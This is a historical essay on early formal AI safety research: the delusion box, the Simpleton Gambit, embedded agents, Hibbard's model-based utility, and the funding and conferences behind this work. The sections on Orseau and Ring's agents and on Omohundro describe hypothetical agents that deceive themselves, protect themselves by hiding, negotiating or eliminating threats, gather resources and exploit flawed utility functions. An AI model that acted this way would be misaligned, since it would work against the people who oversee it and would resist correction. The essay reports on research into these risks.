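Strictly, the argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an agent that already knows how its world works but scores itself as if it didn't. Ring and Orseau expected a learning agent to behave similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau then proved that a learning version explores optimally in the long run, for some ways of weighing the future. But that agent worked only in worlds without randomness. In other worlds, it could mistake noise for information and, as he told Muehlhauser in an interview, stare at a detuned television forever. At the time, he was finishing a fix with Lattimore and Hutter.

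Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI. This is a strange recommendation from a safety point of view. The agent doesn't deceive itself, but its utility function gives it no reason to care about people, including any its experiments might hurt.

### The Simpleton Gambit

The other 2011 paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, is about an agent that can rewrite its own code. The agent evaluates each change the way Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

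As long as nobody else can see the code, this agent has no reason to damage itself. It doesn't even need to install a better program, because it can work out what that program would do and act the same way.

Orseau and Ring then let the environment read the agent's code, so it could reward the agent for changing that code. In what they called the Simpleton Gambit, a trusted scientist offers a person endless happiness, but accepting would make the person "as intelligent as a stone". The agent is offered the maximum reward in every cycle if it replaces itself with a program that performs the same action forever.

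The reward-seeking agent accepts once it is sure enough that the offer is genuine. The threshold is the same as for the delusion box, 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is now the average reward the agent expects if it refuses. For comparison, Orseau and Ring added a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

| Agent | Uses the delusion box? | Accepts the gambit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Yes |
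| Goal-seeking | Yes | Yes, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Unclear |
| Knowledge-seeking | Not consistently | Yes, if it would learn more |
| Survival | Only if its survival depends on it | No |

The prediction-seeking agent has less to gain than the others because it will eventually learn to predict its world anyway. The knowledge-seeking agent, which did best in the delusion box test, does badly here because it will give up its intelligence if it expects the world to become complicated afterwards and stay simple otherwise.

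The theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 assumes a world that doesn't react to the agent's code, so the gambit doesn't contradict it. Without that assumption, an agent can foresee the effects of a modification perfectly, judge them by its original utility function, and still agree to become a simpleton because someone has made it worthwhile.

Self-modification also caused problems for the usual definition of an optimal agent. Hutter's definition compared a learning agent with a fully informed agent that has the same history. If the learning agent turns itself into a simpleton on its first move, the informed agent has to do the same. They then behave identically, so the learning agent counts as optimal. Orseau and Ring looked for a better definition but found none without flaws.

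In the second half of the delusion box paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, so the agent can die. The reward-seeking agent then acts like the survival agent, while a goal-seeking agent might first hide, negotiate or eliminate threats so that it can use its box safely. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must watch the world to avoid danger, but doing so leads to wrong predictions. In some worlds, the survival agent will stop exploring. If an action even briefly seems likely to delete its code, it may never try that action again, and so never find out if the danger has passed.

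These arguments are informal and concern idealized agents, but the list of ways to stay safe is an early expression of the worry, which later became common, that a machine with a harmless goal might act against people to protect itself.

### An agent that is part of its world

In these models, a separate, infinitely fast machine still did the agent's computing. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, where anything might alter them, and had the environment do the computing as well. The agent could then have no more time or memory than its world provides.

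The result is shorter than the formula for AIXI:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\right]$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the content of a block of computer memory at time *t*, and π<sub><t</sub> is everything the block contained before then. The function ρ gives the probability of the next content. As before, *u* is a utility function, and γ<sub>t</sub> determines how much each moment counts. The first line selects the initial content, π<sub>1</sub>, with the highest expected utility among those no longer than the programmers are willing to write.

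The formula has no actions or observations. After the programmers choose the first bits, the world runs on its own. Orseau and Ring illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells and earns utility as long as one pattern inside the square, its "heart", stays intact. Other patterns, called gliders, may drift in and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and if the square has enough cells, it might have to learn about gliders and avoid them. Over time the agent may spread or move until it can no longer be clearly separated from its surroundings.

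An embedded agent can, in principle, predict that its programmers will give it new sensors or faster code, a possibility AIXI can't represent. But no embedded agent can be the best in every possible world, because for any agent there is a world that rewards every agent except that one.

Some critics worried that the definition was too general and lost the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that a framework of inputs and outputs also covers stones, which ignore every input and always give the same output. He added that an AGI might copy and split itself across so many computers that nobody could identify it as a single thing. He told those who found the framework too hard to use, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." He and Ring admitted that they knew very little about ρ, which is meant to describe the actual universe. Without that knowledge,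 the formula is a precise statement of the problem but gives little help in solving it.

MIRI quickly took up Orseau and Ring's model. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) used a similar model to study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof. Such agents face the Löbian obstacle, which Orseau and Ring had avoided by scoring each possible agent from outside instead of asking how it should reason about itself. *Embedded Agency* later started from the same idea.

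### Bill Hibbard's learned models

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been writing about dangerous AI since before most of this research network existed. In 2001 he proposed that intelligent machines should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and work to increase it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize faces better than people do and wouldn't make such a silly mistake.

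They were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky thought that many rules could fit the same examples of happy faces, and that a powerful machine might find the cases where its rule differed from human judgement. He wasn't worried that the machine would be bad at recognizing people.

Hibbard's later work was more mathematical. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), published in a journal in 2012, responded to the delusion box. Hibbard thought that avoiding it by building agents that seek only knowledge was too specialized a solution, since people will want machines that do other things. He suggested that an agent should first learn a model of its environment, then calculate utility from the state of that model. He compared this to caring about his dogs, which were out of sight while he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he wanted them to be well, which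 is different from wanting to see happy dogs.

In formal terms, the agent finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, giving some preference to shorter programs. It then works out utility like this:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Each *z* is a possible history of the hidden states of the world. The agent scores each history and weights the score by that history's probability.

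Hibbard's main example has three switches that follow a fixed cycle of seven positions, except that one of them has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can see two of the switches and scores a point when it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its observations with anything, but it leaves them alone because replacing them wouldn't improve its guesses and would hide disturbances to the cycle. After 50 steps without looking, the chance that the cycle is still undisturbed is only about 60%.

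Hibbard pointed out that he had worked through examples without proving a general theorem. The argument also depends on the randomness, because in a perfectly regular world an agent that had learned the cycle would lose nothing by never looking again. The designers must also describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. If they write "John Smith is healthy", something in the model has to match both John Smith and his health. This is close to the problem Yudkowsky raised about smiling faces, and Hibbard assumed that engineers would solve it.

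*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note on his university's website, answers the objection that the agent's model might be wrong. It argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than self-deception, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die before developing a drug habit.

Hibbard's second proposal of 2012, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, was a two-stage agent. In the first stage the agent only learns a model of the world, including the people in it, and in the second it acts on values it has learned from them. The paper won the Singularity Institute's Turing Prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference (Hobson, 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). Hibbard collected his ideas in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

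### Other theorists

Hibbard described Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI as "closely reasoned but non-mathematical". Omohundro argued from the economic theory of rational choice that almost any advanced agent would protect itself, gather resources and keep its goals. He also thought it would avoid "counterfeit utility", which means satisfying a measure of its goal instead of the goal itself. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does pursue the measure, because the measure is its goal. Both Hibbard and Everitt's group later formalized parts of Omohundro's argument.

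Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, mostly argued for a research programme. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, rejected both rights for machines and attempts to make AI safe by restricting what it can do. They wanted engineers to build systems that hold human values and provably keep them, but they didn't supply such a proof. Yampolskiy also wrote about how to confine a dangerous AI, which suggests he saw some use for restrictions in the meantime.

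András Kornai, a Hungarian mathematical linguist, took a more hopeful view. He drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim freedom and well-being for themselves and, to be consistent, grant them to everyone else who does. If Gewirth was right, a sufficiently rational machine would have to behave morally. Kornai hoped for a formal proof but argued informally. The weak point is the step from "I need freedom" to "everyone has a right to it", which many philosophers reject and a utility maximizer has no obvious reason to take.

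Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who worked in Russia, extended AIXI so that rewards only start the learning process. Their agent then learns and adopts the values of other agents, somewhat as a child does. They formalized this and tested it in a very simple simulated environment, which few theorists did at the time. Their agent still has to decide whose values to adopt, a choice that Dewey's value learner also leaves to its designers.

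In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, proposed on Less Wrong that an agent should choose the best rule for responding to anything it might observe, then follow that rule whatever it sees. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, both players follow the same rule, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Dai wrote the idea as a short procedure but defended it mainly with examples. His proposal became a starting point for MIRI's decision theory.

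Vanessa Kosoy, who published as Vadim Kosoy at the time, did the most technical work of this group. In 2016 she and Alexander Appel defined what it means for a fast algorithm to give the best possible estimates of answers it does not have time to calculate. This is another approach to logical uncertainty, and they supported it with long proofs.

### Working without a group

Working outside the main institutes limited these contributors' readership more clearly than it limited their ideas. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that his prize-winning paper had been "largely forgotten". He felt vindicated when Stuart Russell published a book with very similar proposals. Hibbard had no students or colleagues to develop the two-stage agent, whereas Hutter's group could return to a problem year after year.

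Isolation was only part of the reason, because Orseau and Ring didn't belong to a safety group either. Their models were also easier for others to reuse. Hibbard answered them in his journal paper within a year, and in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter modeled the delusion box as a function between the true reward and the reward the agent sees. A new theorist could test another agent on the box, while Hibbard's two-stage design was harder to use in parts.

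Forum authors could publish immediately and get comments from interested readers, but no editor made them explain their ideas. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a much later part of Kosoy's theory, one reader complained of forgetting what the new symbols meant soon after reading their definitions.

Researchers outside the main institutes could choose their own questions. Orseau and Ring were looking for an equation that might help people build an AGI, and they ran into safety problems in the process. Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky for a decade and still won a prize from Yudkowsky's institute. None of them had to fit into a research agenda or persuade a philosophy faculty that the subject was respectable.

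Only two of these ten theorists later joined the main institutes. Orseau went to DeepMind, and Kosoy became a research associate at MIRI. Ring co-founded Cogitai, a reinforcement learning company, in 2015.

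## Who paid for the research

A formal safety paper costs little beyond its authors' salaries. The Future of Humanity Institute relied mostly on one philanthropist's gift to Oxford, Hutter's group partly on government grants, MIRI on donations, and DeepMind on its investors and then on Google. The table lists the main sums, including the first renewal of MIRI's largest grant.

| Recipient | Source | Sum | Years | Purpose or conditions |
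|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Long-term questions about humanity's future |
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | The effects of future technologies |
| FHI | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| FHI | Private donors | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Various |
| FHI | Future of Life Institute | $1.5 million | From 2015 | A centre for AI policy |
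| ANU | Australian Research Council | Not given | From 2015 | Academic research |
| MIRI | Thiel Foundation | $1.63 million | Until 2015 | None known |
| MIRI | Jed McCaleb | $631,000 | 2013–2014 | None known |
| MIRI | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | Three years from 2015 | Agent Foundations |
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | 2016 | MIRI's two research agendas |
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | Three years from 2017 | General support |

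### Oxford

James Martin, a British writer on computing, provided FHI's first money through the Oxford school that now carries his name. He also argued for the institute whenever he visited. The school wanted research that could change policy, but it gave FHI the job of looking for long-term problems that its other institutes might miss. Few funders would have paid for that work. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer a subject with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI started with none of these.

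Sandberg puts the institute's funding for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts he gives add up to about £4.2 million, or roughly £350,000 a year for all the institute's work. The true total was presumably higher, because his breakdown omits the European Union's money, which paid for the early project on cognitive enhancement.

Sandberg quotes an old Less Wrong comment in which someone from the institute blamed its less relevant work on a lack of unrestricted money, which forced it to "chase academic funding pots". The commenter worried that private donors would then hold that work against the institute.

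The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for the work furthest from AI. Insurers all relied on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could endanger the whole industry at once. The researchers produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

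After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, funding was easier to find. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 sum was more than three times the total in Sandberg's breakdown for the years up to 2016. Much of it went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy was slow to hire and later froze hiring.

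### Canberra

In his online bibliography, Hutter credits Australian Research Council grant DP150104590 for the 2023 Self-AIXI paper and his 2024 textbook, but doesn't give the amount. The council is the Australian government's main funder of university research outside medicine, and the grant number shows that the grant is from its 2015 round.

The council asks other academics to assess proposals. In 2014 few of them would have recognized reward tampering as a research topic, whereas proofs about how fast a predictor learns belonged to an established field with its own conferences. This fits the group's output, which was mostly learning theory. But Hutter had been writing about prediction since his years in Lugano, and he might have produced much the same papers with a different funder.

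MIRI also gave Canberra's safety work a little support. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) counted 36 MIRIx events that MIRI sponsored in 2015. The self-modification paper by Everitt and colleagues grew out of a workshop in that series.

### MIRI's donors

MIRI relied on donations. The figures below come from its tax filings, which the news organization ProPublica collects under the title *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

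| Year | Gifts and grants received | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $948,000 |
| 2015 | $1,584,000 | $1,653,000 |
| 2016 | $2,278,000 | $1,765,000 |

MIRI's spending fell by almost half in 2013, the year it turned to mathematical research. It had given up the Singularity Summit and its training courses, which were expensive but brought in fees. Its income from services dropped from $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,200 in 2013. The research earned nothing, so MIRI came to depend almost entirely on its donors.

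MIRI's largest early donor was the foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. It gave $1,627,000 before it stopped in 2015, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, has given slightly more, but his total includes gifts up to April 2026. Jed McCaleb, who developed two digital currency systems, gave $526,316 in 2013, about 40% of that year's gifts.

Other donors more than made up for the loss of Thiel's support, and MIRI's contributions grew by 28% in 2015. That summer's fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015), an average of about $2,400. With investment income and other receipts, MIRI took in $1.66 million that year and roughly broke even.

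Some of the donors were also researchers. LaVictoire has given $117,199 in total. Bárász and Herreshoff, two of the four people at MIRI's first workshop in 2012, have given about $50,000 each, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind has given $33,104.

These donors didn't require peer review, so MIRI could work on problems that didn't belong to any academic field and publish the results however it liked. Its researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts on its research forum in 2015, and several of that year's results existed only there or in unpublished notes. MIRI set several targets for its 2015 fundraiser and let the amount it raised determine how fast it grew. It hired four researchers that year and began paying research associates at other institutions, including Armstrong at FHI and the independent theorist Vanessa Kosoy.

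### DeepMind's investors

Several people who paid for safety research had also invested early in DeepMind, including Tallinn, Thiel and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Hassabis had gone to the 2010 Singularity Summit to meet Thiel. Fortune (2020) reported that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn and Musk worry about superhuman AI. Both gave money to FHI. Tallinn also gave to MIRI and co-founded two organizations concerned with such risks, the Future of Life Institute and a research centre at Cambridge.

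After Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's safety researchers had a corporate employer and didn't need grants. The largest competition for such grants was open only to universities and other nonprofits, so they couldn't have entered it anyway.

### The 2015 grant competition

Jaan Tallinn alone paid for the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he was persuaded by the many leading AI researchers who had signed its open letter on the subject.

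The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million in its first round of grants. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* required proposals to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, and excluded work that only made it more capable. The institute also wanted research that would otherwise go undone, so a project that suited the US National Science Foundation was generally a poor candidate. Universities could take at most 15% for overheads. Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March and, if the reviewers liked it, a full proposal by 17 May.

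Nearly 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for a total of $105 million, and 37 projects received grants. The awards listed in the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million, about one-sixteenth of the amount requested. The institute has given the total awarded as $6.5 million, about $7 million and $7.1 million.

Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the organization added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. This was partly because the institute had to pay out Musk's gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, and so couldn't spend the whole budget if it funded any one- or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of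 the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before it contributed.

These winners belonged to the network or worked closely with it:

| Winner | Based at | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI policy |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Agent Foundations, including corrigibility |
| Owain Evans | FHI | $227,212 | Inferring people's values from imperfect choices |
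| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | $119,670 | Which AI safety work to fund |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | $50,000 | Systems that predict what a human overseer would do |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | $49,310 | Forecasting AI progress |
| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | $36,750 | Testing MIRI-style self-trusting agents in software |
| Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | $20,000 | Teaching machines human-like concepts |

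Together they won $2.25 million, a third of the total. But two thirds of that went to Bostrom's centre, and the rules reserved centre grants for policy and forecasting. The technical projects in the table, led by Fallenstein, Evans, Christiano, Kumar and Sotala, received $584,000, about 9% of the competition's money. Most of the rest went by design to university researchers outside the network. Open Philanthropy saw the competition as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

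The same competition that funded Fallenstein and Kumar's work also funded an alternative to it. The reviewers gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, Hutter's old institute in Lugano. Steunebrink argued in his proposal that mathematical proofs about self-modifying machines ran into Löb's theorem and depended on unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". He wanted to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and test them against experience.

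The size of the grants also influenced which research was funded. The institute told finalists that a $100,000 proposal had a much better chance than one for $250,000, which had a much better chance than one for $500,000. Many of the projects lasted three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. A theorist can manage on that more easily than a team that has to buy computers. Several strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure was one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

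### Funders who knew the researchers

Open Philanthropy published a list of personal ties along with its reasons for the grant. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped run the competition and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for it. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision and was still a research associate at FHI. Five applicants were current or former FHI employees or associates. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for a job at GiveWell, and Soares, his successor, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

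There were further overlaps among the winners. Stuart Russell won the largest project grant, $342,727. He had drafted the competition's research priorities with Dewey and Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Russell and another winner, Bart Selman of Cornell, became research advisers to MIRI the same year. Money also moved directly between groups. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanked FHI for $8,700 towards the forecasting project for which she had just won her award.

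None of this is evidence that anyone won unfairly. A panel of experts ranked the proposals, and Russell's record made him an obvious candidate. Open Philanthropy's staff, who were not neutral observers, attended the final meeting and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. The field had a few dozen people, so a funder who ruled out the applicants' friends would have struggled to find qualified judges. As a result, the people making funding decisions often knew the people applying.

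Dewey soon joined a funder, Open Philanthropy, as its programme officer for AI risk. In 2016 he spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research while Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI. Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had written papers with MIRI's staff, and Open Philanthropy chose recent papers for review partly to exclude his work.

### The grant of 2016 and its renewal

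Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it had strong reservations about the Agent Foundations research and decided on $500,000 for one year instead. It gave that much because it might have misjudged the research, because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values before almost anyone else, and because MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time answering its questions. It admitted it could have made a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

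Even the smaller sum was MIRI's largest grant so far, and more than a quarter of what it spent that year. MIRI already planned that if its income ever exceeded $3–4 million a year, it would put the surplus into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, up to $5 million in all. The prizes it had awarded, such as Legg's $10,000, were far smaller.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A highly regarded machine learning researcher had sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of *Logical Induction*. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach. By April 2026 it had given MIRI $15.9 million, more than any other donor.

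MIRI's earlier donors had not required outside review. From 2016, part of its income depended on outside reviewers' opinions of its papers, and one enthusiastic reviewer from machine learning helped raise its grant from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year.

### Compared with industry

MIRI spent $8 million in total from 2010 to 2016, and Google paid at least 50 times as much for DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017. At that rate, the £4.2 million in Sandberg's account of FHI would have covered about eight days, and MIRI's seven years of spending about eleven. DeepMind was only one company, so the gap in spending between safety theory and the industry as a whole was far wider.

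The sums given for safety research were small even by the standards of charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted gifts from nine wealthy donors since 2015 to nonprofits that develop AI or study its effects. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave his own AI institute $125 million in a single gift, more than twelve times what Musk had promised for safety research.

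## AGI conferences, workshops and journals

Several of the best-known formal AI safety papers appeared at the AGI conference, a small yearly meeting for people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence. In 2010 there was no obvious venue for a paper arguing mathematically that a reward-maximizing machine would choose to deceive itself. Learning theory conferences focused on how well algorithms learn, and few philosophers would have followed the formulas.

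### A meeting for builders

Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", started the AGI conference series with a few colleagues in 2008. In *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organizers called it the only major series devoted wholly to creating AI with human-level intelligence and beyond. They wanted to return to the field's original goal of building a thinking machine, which most researchers had dropped in favour of programs for narrow tasks.

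Hutter helped run the series from early on. He co-edited the proceedings of the 2010 meeting, held in Lugano in memory of Ray Solomonoff, who had died the year before. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a keynote. Springer took over publishing the proceedings in 2011.

The figures for 2011 in the table come from Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), and the rest from Hutter's bibliography.

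| Year | Place | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lugano | 66 | 29 | 44% |
| 2011 | Mountain View | 103 | 28 | 27% |
| 2012 | Oxford | 80 | 34 | 42% |
| 2013 | Beijing | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| 2014 | Quebec City | 65 | 22 | 34% |
| 2015 | Berlin | 72 | 41 | 57% |
| 2016 | New York | 67 | 24 | 36% |

The overall rate was 40%. The numbers for 2010 and 2011 leave out short papers. With them, the 2011 rate would be 52%.

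According to the AGI Conference's *Prizes*, Ray Kurzweil's website paid $1,000 each for the conference's best paper and best idea in 2013. The best paper was about measures of complexity based on how people think, and the best idea was that machines with limited resources have reason to be curious. The best student paper earned $250.

The 2012 programme is the most useful guide to the mix of topics, and PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists it in full. Of the 34 papers in the six main sessions, 16 were in sessions on cognitive architectures and models. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, with parts for things like memory, attention and motivation. The other three sessions covered mathematical tools (seven papers), universal AI (six) and conceptual questions (five). The programme included a talk on approximating AIXI, an IBM team's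 language interface for robots and a paper called "Stupidity and the Ouroboros Model". Only two of the 34 papers had safety or unintended behaviour in their titles, and Bill Hibbard wrote both.

Each session ended with a long panel discussion among its speakers, so Hibbard had to discuss his work with people trying to build the machines he was worried about.

### Mountain View, August 2011

Google hosted the 2011 AGI conference at its headquarters from 3 to 6 August, and Google employee Moshe Looks chaired it. More than 200 people registered. The organizers said in the AGI Conference's *Announcement* (2011) that the conference had sold out and was the largest so far.

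That year's proceedings included the delusion box, the Simpleton Gambit and Dewey's value learner, along with a paper by Yudkowsky. The AGI Conference announced that Orseau and Ring had won the $1,000 Solomonoff prize for the strongest contribution to AGI theory.

Publication was quick. Authors learned on 23 May that their papers were in, and Springer had the volume online by 19 September.

A workshop on the future of AGI had more safety talks. Steve Omohundro spoke about a safe infrastructure for AGI, and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute asked if copying a human brain in software could help people build a safe AGI. Carl Shulman proposed giving an AGI risk-averse preferences. Such a machine might choose a modest but certain reward for cooperating with people over a gamble on taking control, even if the gamble had a higher expected payoff in resources. Mark Waser offered "rational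 universal benevolence" as a simpler and safer alternative to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. These talks did not have to pass the same review as the papers in the proceedings.

Demis Hassabis also attended, less than a year after founding DeepMind. According to *Report on the fourth conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, linked on Less Wrong, he said the field had no strong theory of how sensing and movement connect with abstract concepts, and suggested looking for one in neuroscience, for example in how the cortex and hippocampus interact. Like most questions at the conference, this one was about how to make AGI work.

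Organizers and authors overlapped. Jürgen Schmidhuber was a programme chair in 2011 and co-wrote the paper that won the best paper prize. Ring worked at Schmidhuber's institute. The overlap shows how small the community was, though it doesn't mean the awards were undeserved.

### Oxford, December 2012

The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the AGI conference at St Anne's College, Oxford, in December 2012 and held its own conference alongside it, on the impacts and risks of AGI. The institute's sessions filled the afternoons of 10 and 11 December. Anyone registered for the AGI conference could attend them free.

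Vincent Müller, a philosopher at the institute, and Bostrom organized the academic side, with help from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. Müller wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that about 150 people attended the main AGI meeting and that the vast majority also came to the sessions on risk. He thanked the AGI researchers for being open to the subject and said they had initiated the connection.

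On the first day of the main conference, Bostrom gave a keynote called "The Superintelligence Control Problem" to people working to build AGI. It came between a talk on robots that learn somewhat as children do and the first session on cognitive architectures. The keynote speakers at the risk conference were Omohundro and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued that security depends on building and maintaining trust.

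The organizers of the risk conference asked for abstracts of 400 to 800 words and promised to publish selected papers in a journal. After double-blind review, they accepted 11 of 39 submissions (28%), compared with 42% at the main conference. The Singularity Institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best safety paper at either meeting, according to the Oxford Martin School. Hibbard won the prize.

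The special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* was due in 2013 but came out in 2014, with nine papers. According to *Volunteers for AGI12?*, a call for helpers, Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson were also due to speak, but neither has a paper in the issue.

Omohundro argued that even a machine programmed only to win at chess might break into computers and rob banks to get more resources. He wanted formal proofs that systems are safe. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions about AI, including one of Omohundro's, and found them poor on the whole, especially the optimistic ones. Miles Brundage argued that giving a machine a set of ethical rules has serious limits, many of which come from ethics itself. Roman Yampolskiy discussed how to stop agents from satisfying their utility functions in useless ways. Goertzel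 described a design that he thought might keep its original, benevolent goals as it grew more intelligent.

The issue also contained Kornai's argument that rational machines would be moral, and Potapov and Rodionov's description of an agent that learns values from others. Judging by Müller's summaries, theirs was the only one of the nine built on AIXI. Most of the formal work was in the main conference, where Orseau and Ring presented their embedded agent and Dewey a theorem about decisions based on causal models. Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California and later at MIRI, had a paper on prior probabilities for logical statements. Participants in MIRI's first workshop had worked on a closely related problem a month earlier.

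Introducing the field, Müller argued that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies studying AGI, just as a 3% chance of a crash is reason enough to get off a plane. But he wasn't sure that rigorous work was possible yet, since nobody knew what form AGI would take. Most proposals assumed an agent with goals, and a superintelligent system might have none. He worried that the efforts could look "more like theological speculation than like science".

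That criticism applies to the formal papers too. A theorem about a utility maximizer is rigorous, but it is informative about future machines only if they resemble one.

Müller also noticed that none of the nine papers used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and only one submission had it in its title. He thought academics had largely come to regard the term as discredited.

### Other places to publish and meet

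The Future of Humanity Institute had held an earlier meeting, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011, with Hassabis among the speakers. The institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes a long weekend in which philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers discussed questions such as what forms intelligence can take. The meeting was much broader in scope than the 2012 conference on risk.

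The AGI community also had its own journal, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which began in 2009. Hutter published a paper in it that year on how an agent can reduce a long history to a small set of useful states. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* appeared there in 2012. Hutter's bibliography lists no papers in the journal from 2010 to 2016, but it lists four from those years in *Theoretical Computer Science*, an established journal.

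From 2015, safety papers could reach a wider audience through workshops at AAAI, a large general AI conference. *Corrigibility* and Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* both appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. At the next year's workshop, Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented the "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from, for example, the best 1% of its options instead of always taking the top one. The top option may score highest because it exploits a mistake in the utility function. Workshop papers usually carry less prestige than main conference papers, but presenting them let safety researchers meet people who would not have gone to an AGI conference.

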